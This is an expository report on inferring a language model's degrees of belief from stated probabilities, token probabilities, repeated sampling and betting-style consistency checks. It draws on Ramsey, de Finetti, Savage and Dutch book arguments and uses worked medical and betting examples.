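# Inferring language model credences from betting behavior and logical consistency checks

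## What is a language model's credence, and why would anyone infer it?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is sure it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 1 in rain, and someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5. Philosophers and economists use credences to describe how people think and act under uncertainty. In recent years researchers have extended the idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). If a model has credences, researchers cannot observe them directly. They have to infer them from the probabilities the model states, the choices it makes, and how consistent its answers to related questions are.

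Suppose a patient describes symptoms to a medical assistant that runs on a language model and asks whether to have a test. The assistant advises against it, and the patient turns out to be ill. The assistant may have assigned the illness a low probability and given advice that was sensible on that assumption, or it may have assigned a high probability and given too little weight to what the patient stood to lose. The advice would be the same in both cases. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which a medical agent fails to ask a patient follow-up questions either because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it counts the questions as a burden on the patient. A developer who knew the cause would know what to fix.

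### Beliefs, values and the choice between them

The assistant's advice depends on its credence that the patient is ill and on the utilities of the possible outcomes. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a textbook chapter on Bayesian epistemology, treats credence as a purely representational attitude, meaning that it concerns how likely something is and not whether it would be welcome. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for somebody. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", and one of its examples is a doctor's appointment that may catch a disease early or waste everyone's money.

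Here are some invented utilities for the patient. The test costs 10 points in money and worry, which the top row already subtracts.

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 60 | 90 |
| No test | 10 | 100 |

If *p* is the credence that the patient is ill, testing has an expected utility of 60*p* + 90(1 − *p*), or 90 − 30*p*, and not testing has an expected utility of 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one sixth. An assistant with a credence of 0.05 should advise against the test (95.5 for not testing versus 88.5 for testing), and one with a credence of 0.40 should recommend it (78 for testing versus 64 for not testing).

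Now suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.40 and only one of its utilities differs from the patient's. It scores an undetected illness at 50, where the patient would score it at 10. Not testing then has an expected utility of 80 and testing still has 78, so this assistant also advises against the test. An observer can infer from the advice that the credence was below some threshold, but that threshold depends on the utilities. It is one sixth with the patient's real utilities and one half with the distorted ones.

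Attitudes to risk make credences even harder to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) counts risk aversion among the major challenges to expected utility theory. An assistant that gave extra weight to the worst outcome could recommend the test at credences well below one sixth.

### Serving the user by one's own lights

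The assistant with a credence of 0.05 made a mistake about the world. The one with a credence of 0.40 made no such mistake, and failed the patient in a different way. Belief-relative alignment is a name for what only the former has: it chose what best served the user's goals given its own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were true. As a formula,

$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{s \in S} P_{AI}(s)\, U_{user}(a, s)$$

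where *A* is the set of available actions, *S* the set of possible states of the world (here, ill and healthy), $P_{AI}(s)$ the AI's credence in state *s*, and $U_{user}(a,s)$ the utility for the user of taking action *a* in that state. The probabilities belong to the AI and the utilities belong to the user.

This is close to Christiano's older notion of "intent alignment", which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes as the property of trying to do what a human wants. The definition allows for mistakes but not malice. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) formalises it as choosing the action that the AI expects to have the most value given the human's goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that an intent-aligned system needs a hypothesis about what the user wants, and acts on that hypothesis. The assistant may be as unsure about how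 much the patient dreads the test as it is about the illness. The formula can account for this if each state *s* describes the user's wishes as well as the user's health, but the AI then needs credences about both.

The definition is appealing because it separates what a system is trying to do from what it knows, but it is very easy to satisfy on paper. In the table above, advising against the test is the best choice for every credence below one sixth, and advising in favour is the best choice for every credence above it, so either recommendation serves the user under some credence. Unless somebody can determine $P_{AI}$ independently, the claim that an AI serves its user by its own beliefs has almost no content in a case like this one. This is a large part of the reason to infer a model's credences. *Alignment of Language Agents* reported in 2021 that nobody knew how to express an AI's "trying"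 mathematically. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) has since proposed a formal definition of intention, but that definition depends on the agent's subjective beliefs and utility, so it needs the same unobserved quantity.

### Three ways to get a number

The obvious way to learn a model's credence is to ask the model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of asking a model how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the model replies 75%, researchers take its credence to be 0.75. In this report, a stated probability is the number a model gives when asked how confident it is.

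A researcher with access to a language model's token probabilities can get a number for its credence without asking the model to state one. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told models to reply with only T or F, then divided the probability of T by the combined probability of T and F. If T has probability 0.60, F has 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, the result is 0.75.

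The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street explain that if the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer a credence of about 0.95 in that answer; if it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer about 0.40 for Fincher. Pal and colleagues sampled 100 answers to a question and used another model to judge how many meant the same as the answer the first model gives when sampling is switched off.

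These procedures need not agree. A stated probability is itself one draw from a distribution: *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that behind a reply of "95%" there are probabilities for other digits in place of the 9 and the 5, and the usual practice throws them away. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses them, with the formula

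$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

where *P*(*d*) is the probability that the first digit after the decimal point is *d*, and the added 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If a model puts 0.6 on the digit 9, 0.3 on 7 and 0.1 on 5, it will most often state a confidence in the nineties, yet *c* is 0.85.

Repeated sampling depends on settings that the user picks. The most important is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. The network first gives each token *k* a raw score $x_k$, and converts the scores into probabilities by

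$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose that a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and that "Yes" scores 2 points higher. The same model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.88 at a temperature *T* of 1, 0.98 at 0.5, and 0.73 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no tokens excluded from the draw, as the least distorting choice. They add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should track a credence. There is some reason to think they would not, because an agent with a credence of 0.6 in Fincher that always gave its best answer would name him 100 times out of 100.

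Token probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, because credences attach to propositions rather than tokens. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so one might add up their probabilities. But Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of the token "Yes" with a 12% probability of the token "probably" into a single degree of belief. Rewording the question also changes these probabilities.

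The probability a model assigns to an answer can depend heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given on four question sets, held each answer and its stated probability fixed, and recomputed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. They averaged over the tokens so that long answers would not score lower just because of their length. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling would remove the difference. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, which suggests that token probability partly measures how well an answer fits the requested format.

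Stated probabilities can also differ widely from token probabilities on the same questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence. They found no such consistent gap on easier tests, and models of this size are a poor guide to the largest ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the confidence larger models state varies less when the request for it is reworded.

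*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations* assumes that the digits a model states and its token probabilities measure the same underlying belief. That may be true, but the assumption needs support. Whether models have credences is a separate dispute, and Keeling and Street's objections apply even if models do have them.

### Four properties that come apart

A researcher who has obtained a probability of illness for each patient can judge those probabilities in at least four ways. Accuracy is how close they are to the truth. Calibration is how well they match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the patients given a probability of 0.7 should be ill. Coherence is how well they obey the laws of probability, such as the law that the probabilities of "ill" and "not ill" sum to 1. Action-consistency is how well the stated probabilities match what the model does.

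A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true credence. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.25 for reporting 0.1. To measure calibration, many researchers use expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

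This example has 100 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and three invented assistants. The patients' utilities are the same as in the earlier table, so a patient should be tested if the probability of illness is above one sixth.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of "ill" | 0.2 for everyone | 0.6 for the ill, 0.3 for the healthy | 0.9 for everyone |
| Stated probability of "not ill" | 0.7 for everyone | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.1 for everyone |
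| Advice | Test everyone | Test only those at 0.6 | Test everyone |
| Brier score for "ill" | 0.16 | 0.104 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error for "ill" | 0 | 0.32 | 0.7 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated on illness but does not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. It is also incoherent, because its probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 sum to 0.9 instead of 1. Assistant B has the best Brier score and separates the ill from the healthy without error, but it is badly calibrated, because every patient it gives a 0.6 probability of illness is ill and no patient it gives 0.3 is. Assistant C is coherent and acts exactly in line with its probabilities, but they are very inaccurate.

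Assistant B sends the right 20 people for the test, but a stated probability of 0.3 is well above one sixth, so given its stated probabilities and the patients' utilities, it should have sent all 100. Either the stated probabilities are not the ones that govern its advice, or it is using different utilities. Its advice does fit its stated probabilities under the distorted utilities from before, whose threshold was one half. Yamin and colleagues also stress that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith, while a language model can state probabilities that have little to do with its decisions, for instance because later training distorted how it reports them. Calibration does not settle whether a model is reporting its own credences either, since, as Keeling and Street note, it could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

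### Choices and logical relations as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* says epistemologists study, among other things, how a rational person's beliefs must cohere and how they must show up in decisions. An outside observer can test beliefs against either requirement.

A series of decisions reveals more than a single one. Suppose an observer varies the burden of the test, which was 10 points, and records where the advice switches from testing to not testing. With the patient's utilities, the switch should come when the burden reaches 60 times the credence, so a switch at 8 points implies a credence of about 0.13. This is a revealed credence, the degree of belief that would best explain the choices, given assumptions about preferences. Bets, the classical measure of belief, work on the same principle with money as the prize. The inferred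 credence depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If the assistant scores an undetected illness at 50 instead of 10, the switch should come at 20 times the credence, and a switch at 8 points implies a credence of 0.40.

Checking whether a model's answers are logically consistent requires no assumptions about its preferences. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a patient has a fever, 0.3 that the patient is ill if there is a fever, and 0.1 that the patient is ill if there is none. The laws of probability then require the overall probability of illness to be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2. If the model gives 0.35 when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. This shows that there is an error before the diagnosis is known, but not which number is wrong.

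## How did Ramsey and de Finetti derive degrees of belief from choices?

In the medical example, an observer could work out the assistant's credence from the point at which its advice switched, but only by assuming its utilities. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, addressed this problem in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. His procedure uses a person's choices to work out first their utilities and then their credences. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who developed his own theory independently at about the same time, defined a degree of belief more directly, as the price at which a person would trade a bet.

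Ramsey rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, because people often feel nothing at all about the things they are surest of. He proposed to measure a belief by its effect on action. One of his illustrations is a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone in a field and wonders whether to walk over and ask. Let *r* be the value of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *c* the cost of the longest walk he would make in order to ask. If *p* is his credence that he is on the right road, asking and not asking are equally good at that distance:

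$$r - c = pr + (1-p)w, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - \frac{c}{r-w}$$

If the right place is worth 100 points more to him than the wrong one, and he would accept a walk that loses him up to 20 points, his credence is 0.80. This calculation is like the one with the medical test and has the same weakness, since somebody has to supply the two point values.

The traditional way to measure someone's belief was to offer a bet and find the worst odds the person would take. Ramsey thought this fundamentally sound but inexact. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change what a person thinks. So he constructed a scale of utility before measuring any credence other than one half.

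### Ramsey's procedure

The exception is a credence of one half in a proposition whose truth does not in itself matter to the person under study. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral, though the term has nothing to do with morality. A simple proposition is ethically neutral for someone if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to that person. For an Arsenal supporter, "Arsenal will win on Saturday" is not neutral, but "This coin will land heads" probably is, as long as nothing else depends on the toss.

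An experimenter can find out whether a woman believes this proposition to degree one half without yet having any way to measure belief. Suppose she prefers £100 to nothing. The experimenter lets her choose between two gambles: £100 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or nothing if heads and £100 if tails. If she is indifferent, her credence in heads is 0.5. To see why, write *c* for that credence, *x* for £100 and *y* for nothing. Her indifference means that

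$$c\,U(x) + (1-c)\,U(y) = (1-c)\,U(x) + c\,U(y)$$

which rearranges to $(2c-1)(U(x)-U(y)) = 0$. The two utilities differ, so *c* must be one half, and the experimenter knows this without knowing how much she values £100.

This step assumes that she chooses by expected utility and that the toss doesn't change what the money is worth to her. It also assumes that her credence in tails is 1 − *c*, which follows from a law of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists this among the presuppositions of his definitions. Philosophers have also questioned whether any proposition is neutral, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new representation theorem that avoids the notion. A representation theorem is a proof that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, some set of credences and utilities describes that person as maximising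 expected utility.

With the coin in hand, the experimenter can compare differences in value. Take four outcomes α, β, γ and δ, and suppose that the woman is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails". Heads and tails have equal weight, so *U*(α) + *U*(δ) = *U*(β) + *U*(γ), and the step from β up to α is therefore as large as the step from δ up to γ. The simplest use of this is to find midpoints. If she is indifferent between £40 for certain and a toss for £100 or nothing, then £40 lies halfway between nothing and £100 in utility. Repeating the test on each half might give these invented results:

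| Sum of money | £0 | £16 | £40 | £68 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The choice of 0 and 100 for the ends is arbitrary, as it is for the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, but the ratios between differences are not. Ramsey laid down eight axioms to guarantee such a scale for everything the woman might care about. Among other things, her preferences must be transitive, so if she prefers α to β and β to γ, she prefers α to γ. Any two neutral propositions that she believes to degree one half must give the same results. For every gap in value there must be an outcome that fills it exactly, and no outcome may be infinitely better than another. These last conditions are much harder to defend as requirements of reason than transitivity is. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, says they are mainly for mathematical convenience, to ensure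 that utilities are real numbers. No actual person has preferences that fine, so in practice the method gives a credence within some margin.

The experimenter can now measure the woman's credence in any other proposition, say that it will snow on Friday. If she is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that gives β if *p* is true and γ if it is false, her credence in *p* is

$$P(p) = \frac{U(\alpha) - U(\gamma)}{U(\beta) - U(\gamma)}$$

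Suppose she is indifferent between £16 and a ticket that pays £100 if it snows. Her credence in snow is then (25 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.25. Dividing £16 by £100 would have given 0.16. The formula assumes that her credence comes out the same whichever prizes the experimenter uses. It also assumes that the utilities of β and γ already take *p* into account. Snow is not ethically neutral for a skier, so the experimenter has to place "£100 and snow" on her scale, rather than £100 alone.

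Ramsey measured conditional beliefs in a similar way. For a credence in *A* given *B*, the experimenter offers a gamble that depends on *A* if *B* is true and leaves the person with a fixed outcome if *B* is false. Ramsey distinguished this from the credence the person would have in *A* after learning *B*, because learning *B* might change her other opinions for purely psychological reasons.

Ramsey proved the laws of probability from these definitions and the axioms. The multiplication law follows from comparing two gambles. A gamble worth 1 if both *A* and *B* are true, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of *P*(*A* and *B*). By the definition of conditional credence, the woman is indifferent between this gamble and one with utility *P*(*A* given *B*) if *B* is true and 0 if it is false. The second gamble has an expected utility of *P*(*B*) × *P*(*A* given *B*), so this must equal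 *P*(*A* and *B*).

Ramsey added that if a person's degrees of belief broke these laws, her choices would depend on how someone presented the options, and a cunning bettor could make a set of bets with her that she would lose overall whatever happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned this only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to prove.

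### Betting quotients and Dutch books

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, imagined a person who must name a price for a bet before knowing which side of it she will take. A bet on *H* with stake *S* pays *S* if *H* is true and nothing otherwise. If she names the price *qS*, she must be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. The number *q* is her betting quotient for *H*. A buyer gains *S* − *qS* if *H* is true and loses *qS* if it is false.

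After she names a price, her opponent chooses the stake and whether to buy or sell the bet, so she has a reason to name a price she regards as fair. The opponent can sell to her if her price is higher than she thinks the bet is worth, or buy from her if it is lower. De Finetti defined her degree of belief as this price, whereas for Ramsey the price was evidence about her belief and had to be converted to a utility scale.

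A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at her own prices, that together guarantee her a loss. If she prices a bet on *A* and a bet on not-*A* at 0.60 each, and each pays 1 if it wins, a bookmaker can sell her both for 1.20. Exactly one of the bets wins, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.20. If she had priced both at 0.40, the bookmaker could have bought both from her for 0.80 and collected 1, and she would again have lost 0.20.

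By the Dutch book theorem, an opponent can guarantee a loss for anyone whose betting quotients break the laws of probability. The bets the opponent uses depend on which law is broken. Suppose each bet pays 1 if its proposition is true. Someone who sets a negative price for a bet would pay another person to take it, and loses at least that payment whether or not the bet pays out. Someone who prices a bet on a certainty below 1 would sell it at that price and have to pay out 1, while someone who prices it above 1 would buy it and get back only 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, and the price of a bet on "one or the other" differs from the sum of their separate prices, the opponent buys whichever is cheaper, the combined bet or the pair of separate bets, sells the other, and keeps the difference.

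A little algebra covers any finite list of possibilities of which exactly one will come true. Let the agent's quotients be $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and the stakes $S_1, \dots, S_n$, where a negative stake means that she sells. If possibility *h* comes true, her gain is

$$G_h = S_h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i S_i$$

When all the stakes equal *S*, this is *S*(1 − Σ*q*) for every *h*. She therefore loses in every case if her quotients sum to more than 1 and *S* is positive, or if they sum to less than 1 and *S* is negative.

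The same formula shows why coherent prices rule out a guaranteed loss. If the quotients are nonnegative and sum to 1, the average of the gains, weighted by their quotients, is zero whatever the stakes, so the gains cannot all be losses. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the general result, the converse Dutch book theorem, which states that if betting quotients obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

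Hájek complains that presentations of the argument often leave out the converse. Without it, the argument leaves open the possibility that people who obey the laws of probability are just as exposed as people who break them. He compares this to warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, which is true but equally true of people who keep it.

The converse holds only within limits. Kemeny and Lehman, for instance, allowed only finitely many bets. Whether the converse holds also depends on what "guaranteed" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the laws require certainty only about truths of propositional logic, someone can obey them all and still bet that a surface is both red and green all over, a bet that is bound to lose.

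De Finetti's treatment of conditional probability uses a called-off bet, in which the seller refunds the price if the condition fails. Suppose an agent has these three prices for a stake of 1:

- 0.50 for a bet on *B*
- 0.60 for a bet on *A* if *B*, with a refund if *B* is false
- 0.40 for a bet on *A* and *B* together

None of them looks odd by itself. But the multiplication law requires the third to be 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.30, so the agent is overpricing the joint bet. A bookmaker sells her that bet and buys the other two from her, taking a stake of only 0.60 on *B*:

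| Bookmaker's trade | Paid or received at the start | *A* and *B* | *B* without *A* | Not *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the bet on *A* and *B* | +0.40 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the called-off bet on *A* if *B* | −0.60 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.60 (refund) |
| Buy a bet on *B* with a stake of 0.60 | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Total | −0.50 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The bookmaker pays 0.50 and collects 0.60 in every case, so the agent always loses 0.10. The outcomes are equal because the stake of 0.60 on *B* matches the refund on the called-off bet. With stakes scaled like this, the guaranteed profit is always the gap between the joint price and the product of the other two prices. If the joint price had been 0.20, the bookmaker would have reversed all three trades and again made 0.10. Guaranteed profit can also measure how inconsistent a forecaster is, which is the idea behind the arbitrage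 metric for language models.

### Probabilities and utilities from the same preferences

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, combined Ramsey's aim with de Finetti's view of probability in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory is about acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, as "no test" in the medical example assigned an undetected illness to one state and good health with no expense to the other. Savage gave a list of postulates about a person's preferences among acts. He proved that if the preferences satisfy them, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *U* that is fixed apart from its zero and unit, such that the person prefers the act *f* to the act *g* just when

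$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,U(g(s))$$

(The sum becomes an integral when there are infinitely many states, as Savage's postulates require.)

Savage reversed Ramsey's order by deriving credences before utilities. He started with comparisons of likelihood. Someone who would rather have a prize if it snows than the same prize if the train is late thinks snow is more likely than a late train. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because it is the same on both sides. To turn comparisons into numbers, one can use a finely divided set of equally likely events, such as the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses. If someone prefers a ticket that wins if it snows to one that wins on 300 of those results, but prefers a ticket that wins on 310 of them to the snow ticket, their credence in snow is between 0.293 and 0.303. More tosses would narrow the range. Once the credences are known,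 one can derive utilities from choices among gambles.

Savage's most famous postulate is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, a preference between them should depend only on the states where they differ. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate this principle but that many people find reasonable. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, while the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins both bets. No set of credences fits both choices under Savage's theory, and the value of money can't explain them because every bet has the same prize.

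Savage also needed outcomes to have the same value in every state. If £100 is worth more to someone when it snows, a preference for the snow ticket could come from belief or from desire, and more than one pair of probabilities and utilities would fit the same choices. His theory also requires preferences among impossible acts, such as one that gives a patient perfect health in every state, including the state in which the patient is ill.

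Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a simpler derivation in "A Definition of Subjective Probability" (1963). They assumed that the person already understands known chances, such as those of a roulette wheel, and used them to measure beliefs about events without known chances, such as a horse race. An act assigns to each possible winner of the race a roulette ticket with stated chances of various prizes. Preferences among roulette tickets fix the utilities of the prizes, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s. Anscombe and Aumann added two conditions. Replacing a prize with a better one must not make an act worse, and the person must not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Together with the standard axioms for roulette tickets, these conditions give each horse a unique probability of winning, even when there are only a few horses.

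Their method gives an easy test. If the woman from the earlier example is indifferent between winning £100 if it snows and a 25% chance of winning £100 on a wheel, her credence in snow is 0.25. The experimenter does not need to know that she values £40 at half of £100, because the value of the prize cancels. But the test assumes that she believes the wheel's stated chances, so it measures one probability against another instead of deriving probability from preferences alone. It also keeps Savage's assumption that money is worth the same to her in snow as in sunshine.

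### Can bets measure belief?

The most familiar difficulty with de Finetti's prices is the declining value of money. The woman in the example has coherent credences of 0.25 in snow and 0.75 in no snow, but she values a £100 ticket on snow at £16 and a £100 ticket on no snow at £68. An observer who divided those values by £100 to get her credences would get 0.16 and 0.68, which add up to 0.84 rather than 1, and would wrongly conclude that she was incoherent.

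De Finetti responded by keeping the stakes small, since the value of money is nearly proportional to its amount over a range of a few pounds. Ramsey had already seen a drawback to small stakes, a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a middle range of stakes may avoid both problems, but it would cover only some situations. The alternative is to state the bets in units of utility. Hájek objects that utilities usually come from a representation theorem like Ramsey's, which already provides an argument that credences should obey the laws of probability and so makes the Dutch book redundant. That is a fair criticism of the Dutch book as a proof, but it matters much less to somebody who only wants to measure a credence, since they can use Ramsey's scale or the roulette wheel without a bookmaker.

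People may also dislike betting, or like it too much. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong will refuse good odds, and we can't infer from her refusal how likely she thinks the event is. Ramsey replied that everybody is in effect betting all the time. A person who goes to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run. Most of the options in Ramsey's method need not look like wagers, so a moral objection to gambling need not affect how people choose between them.

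De Finetti instead required the person to name a price, which removes the option of refusing but can distort the answer in another way. Suppose someone must post odds on a mathematical conjecture that she knows is either provable or refutable, though she has no idea which. Her credence may well be 0.5. But any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, because logic already settles the question, while a price of 0 or 1 might be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she may do better to post an extreme number that does not match her evidence. Even on ordinary questions, buying and selling prices can differ, because a seller has the money now and a buyer has to wait for it.

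Ramsey's worry that a bet may change the belief it is meant to measure has no general solution. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour, he becomes less confident about her mood. Called-off bets can misrepresent beliefs even more badly. You might think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would be unlikely ever to know, because the CIA is good at hiding such things. But a bet that you would know, called off if there is no spying, would be worth a lot to you, because once you found out that the condition held, you would be almost sure to win.

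One reply is to ask about preferences without placing any bets. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the powers of the Almighty who could offer whole courses of the world as options. Asking someone which of two gambles she would prefer avoids the side effects of a real bet, but her answer then depends on how well she can predict her own choices. Another reply is to use only propositions that the bet cannot affect. Hájek rejects that restriction for the Dutch book argument, which is meant to condemn every violation of the laws of probability, including those that involve propositions a bet can affect. An experimenter doesn't need to cover every case and can choose different questions. For example, the experimenter could ask about snow on Friday, which a bet is unlikely to affect, rather than about the bettor's own future behaviour.

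Most Dutch books also depend on what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of the separate bets. This fails for the woman with the snow tickets. Separately, the tickets are worth £16 and £68 to her, but together they guarantee her £100, so she would be foolish to swap the pair for £84. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which two bets are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A man with four dollars needs two for his bus fare. He might risk two dollars on either bet for the chance of a newspaper to read on the ride, but he would not make both bets and risk having to walk home.

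Stating the bets in units of utility deals with cases like these if we also assume that utilities add up across bets. The philosopher Brad Armendt defends the principle by arguing that someone who values a bet on "*A* or *B*" differently from a pair of bets on *A* and on *B* is valuing the same thing in two different ways. Critics reply that adding one bet can change the value of another, as in the bus stop example. The principle looks weakest for infinite sets. In an example by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, which Hájek retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she is expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but taking them all gets her expelled. For two or three bets with small stakes, the principle is a reasonable approximation.

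Whether a person with incoherent credences is irrational is a separate dispute. Read literally, the Dutch book argument is only advice about money, and not very good advice, since she may never meet a clever bookmaker and can decline to bet if she does. Hájek compares it to telling people to avoid Venice because anyone who goes there might die painfully in Venice. He also observes that the same theorem supports a "Czech book" argument for being incoherent, because a generous bookmaker could guarantee the agent a profit by reversing every trade. His answer is to let agents accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. A coherent agent can then also be guaranteed a profit, if somebody sells her the bets cheaply enough, but only an incoherent agent can be guaranteed a loss.

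Even if incoherence always lost people money, that would not make their beliefs faulty. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability. People threatened this way would have an excellent reason to become coherent, but it would have no bearing on what is true.

Armendt and Brian Skyrms therefore treat the loss as a dramatic illustration of a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. The agent who prices *A* and not-*A* at 0.60 each values a certain return of 1 at 1.20 when it comes in two parts, and presumably at 1 when it comes whole. This account is convincing for simple violations of additivity, but less so for someone who is only 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard about the proof. She violates the laws if they require certainty about all necessary truths, yet she need not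 have given the same thing two different values, and it is hard to see how confident she should be instead, given her evidence.

Christensen tried to remove betting from the argument. He argued that credences *sanction* certain bets as fair, whether or not the person would ever make them, and that for a simple agent who cares only about money, and values every pound equally, incoherent credences sanction a certain loss. He located the fault in the simple agent's beliefs and concluded that the same beliefs are faulty in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that credences cannot sanction a bet without some preferences, so the example shows only that the agent's credences and preferences are faulty in combination. It also reports a deeper objection from Brian Hedden. Anyone who calls a bet fair when its expected value is zero, and calculates that value by giving not-*H*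 a weight of 1 minus the credence in *H*, has already assumed part of what the argument was supposed to prove. Ramsey's test for a credence of one half makes the same assumption.

A conditional claim survives. If someone values bets by their expected utility and her credences are incoherent, then her valuations are self-defeating, and one can discover this from her credences without knowing more about the world than she does. Ramsey had already moved in this direction in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he gave up the psychological reading of his earlier paper and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, incoherent prices show that no single set of credences, combined with expected utility, can account for all of them.

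## Can a model's beliefs be tested when its preferences are unknown?

Incoherent prices may fit no set of credences, and coherent prices fit too many to show which set the bettor holds. Suppose a farmer will pay up to 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if her harvest fails. She may have a credence of 0.8 that it will fail, or she may have a credence of 0.5 and value money four times as much if it fails, because she will need it more.

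Both answers come from the same equation. Let *c* be her credence in *A*, and let *k* be the value of money to her if *A* is true, relative to its value if *A* is false. If she buys the ticket for 0.80, she ends up 0.20 ahead if *A* is true and 0.80 behind if it is false. At the highest price she would pay, the two possibilities balance:

$$c \times k \times 0.20 = (1-c) \times 0.80, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{4}{4+k}$$

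If money is worth the same to her either way, *k* is 1 and her credence is 0.8. If money is worth four times as much after a failed harvest, *k* is 4 and her credence is 0.5. If it is worth sixteen times as much, her credence is 0.2.

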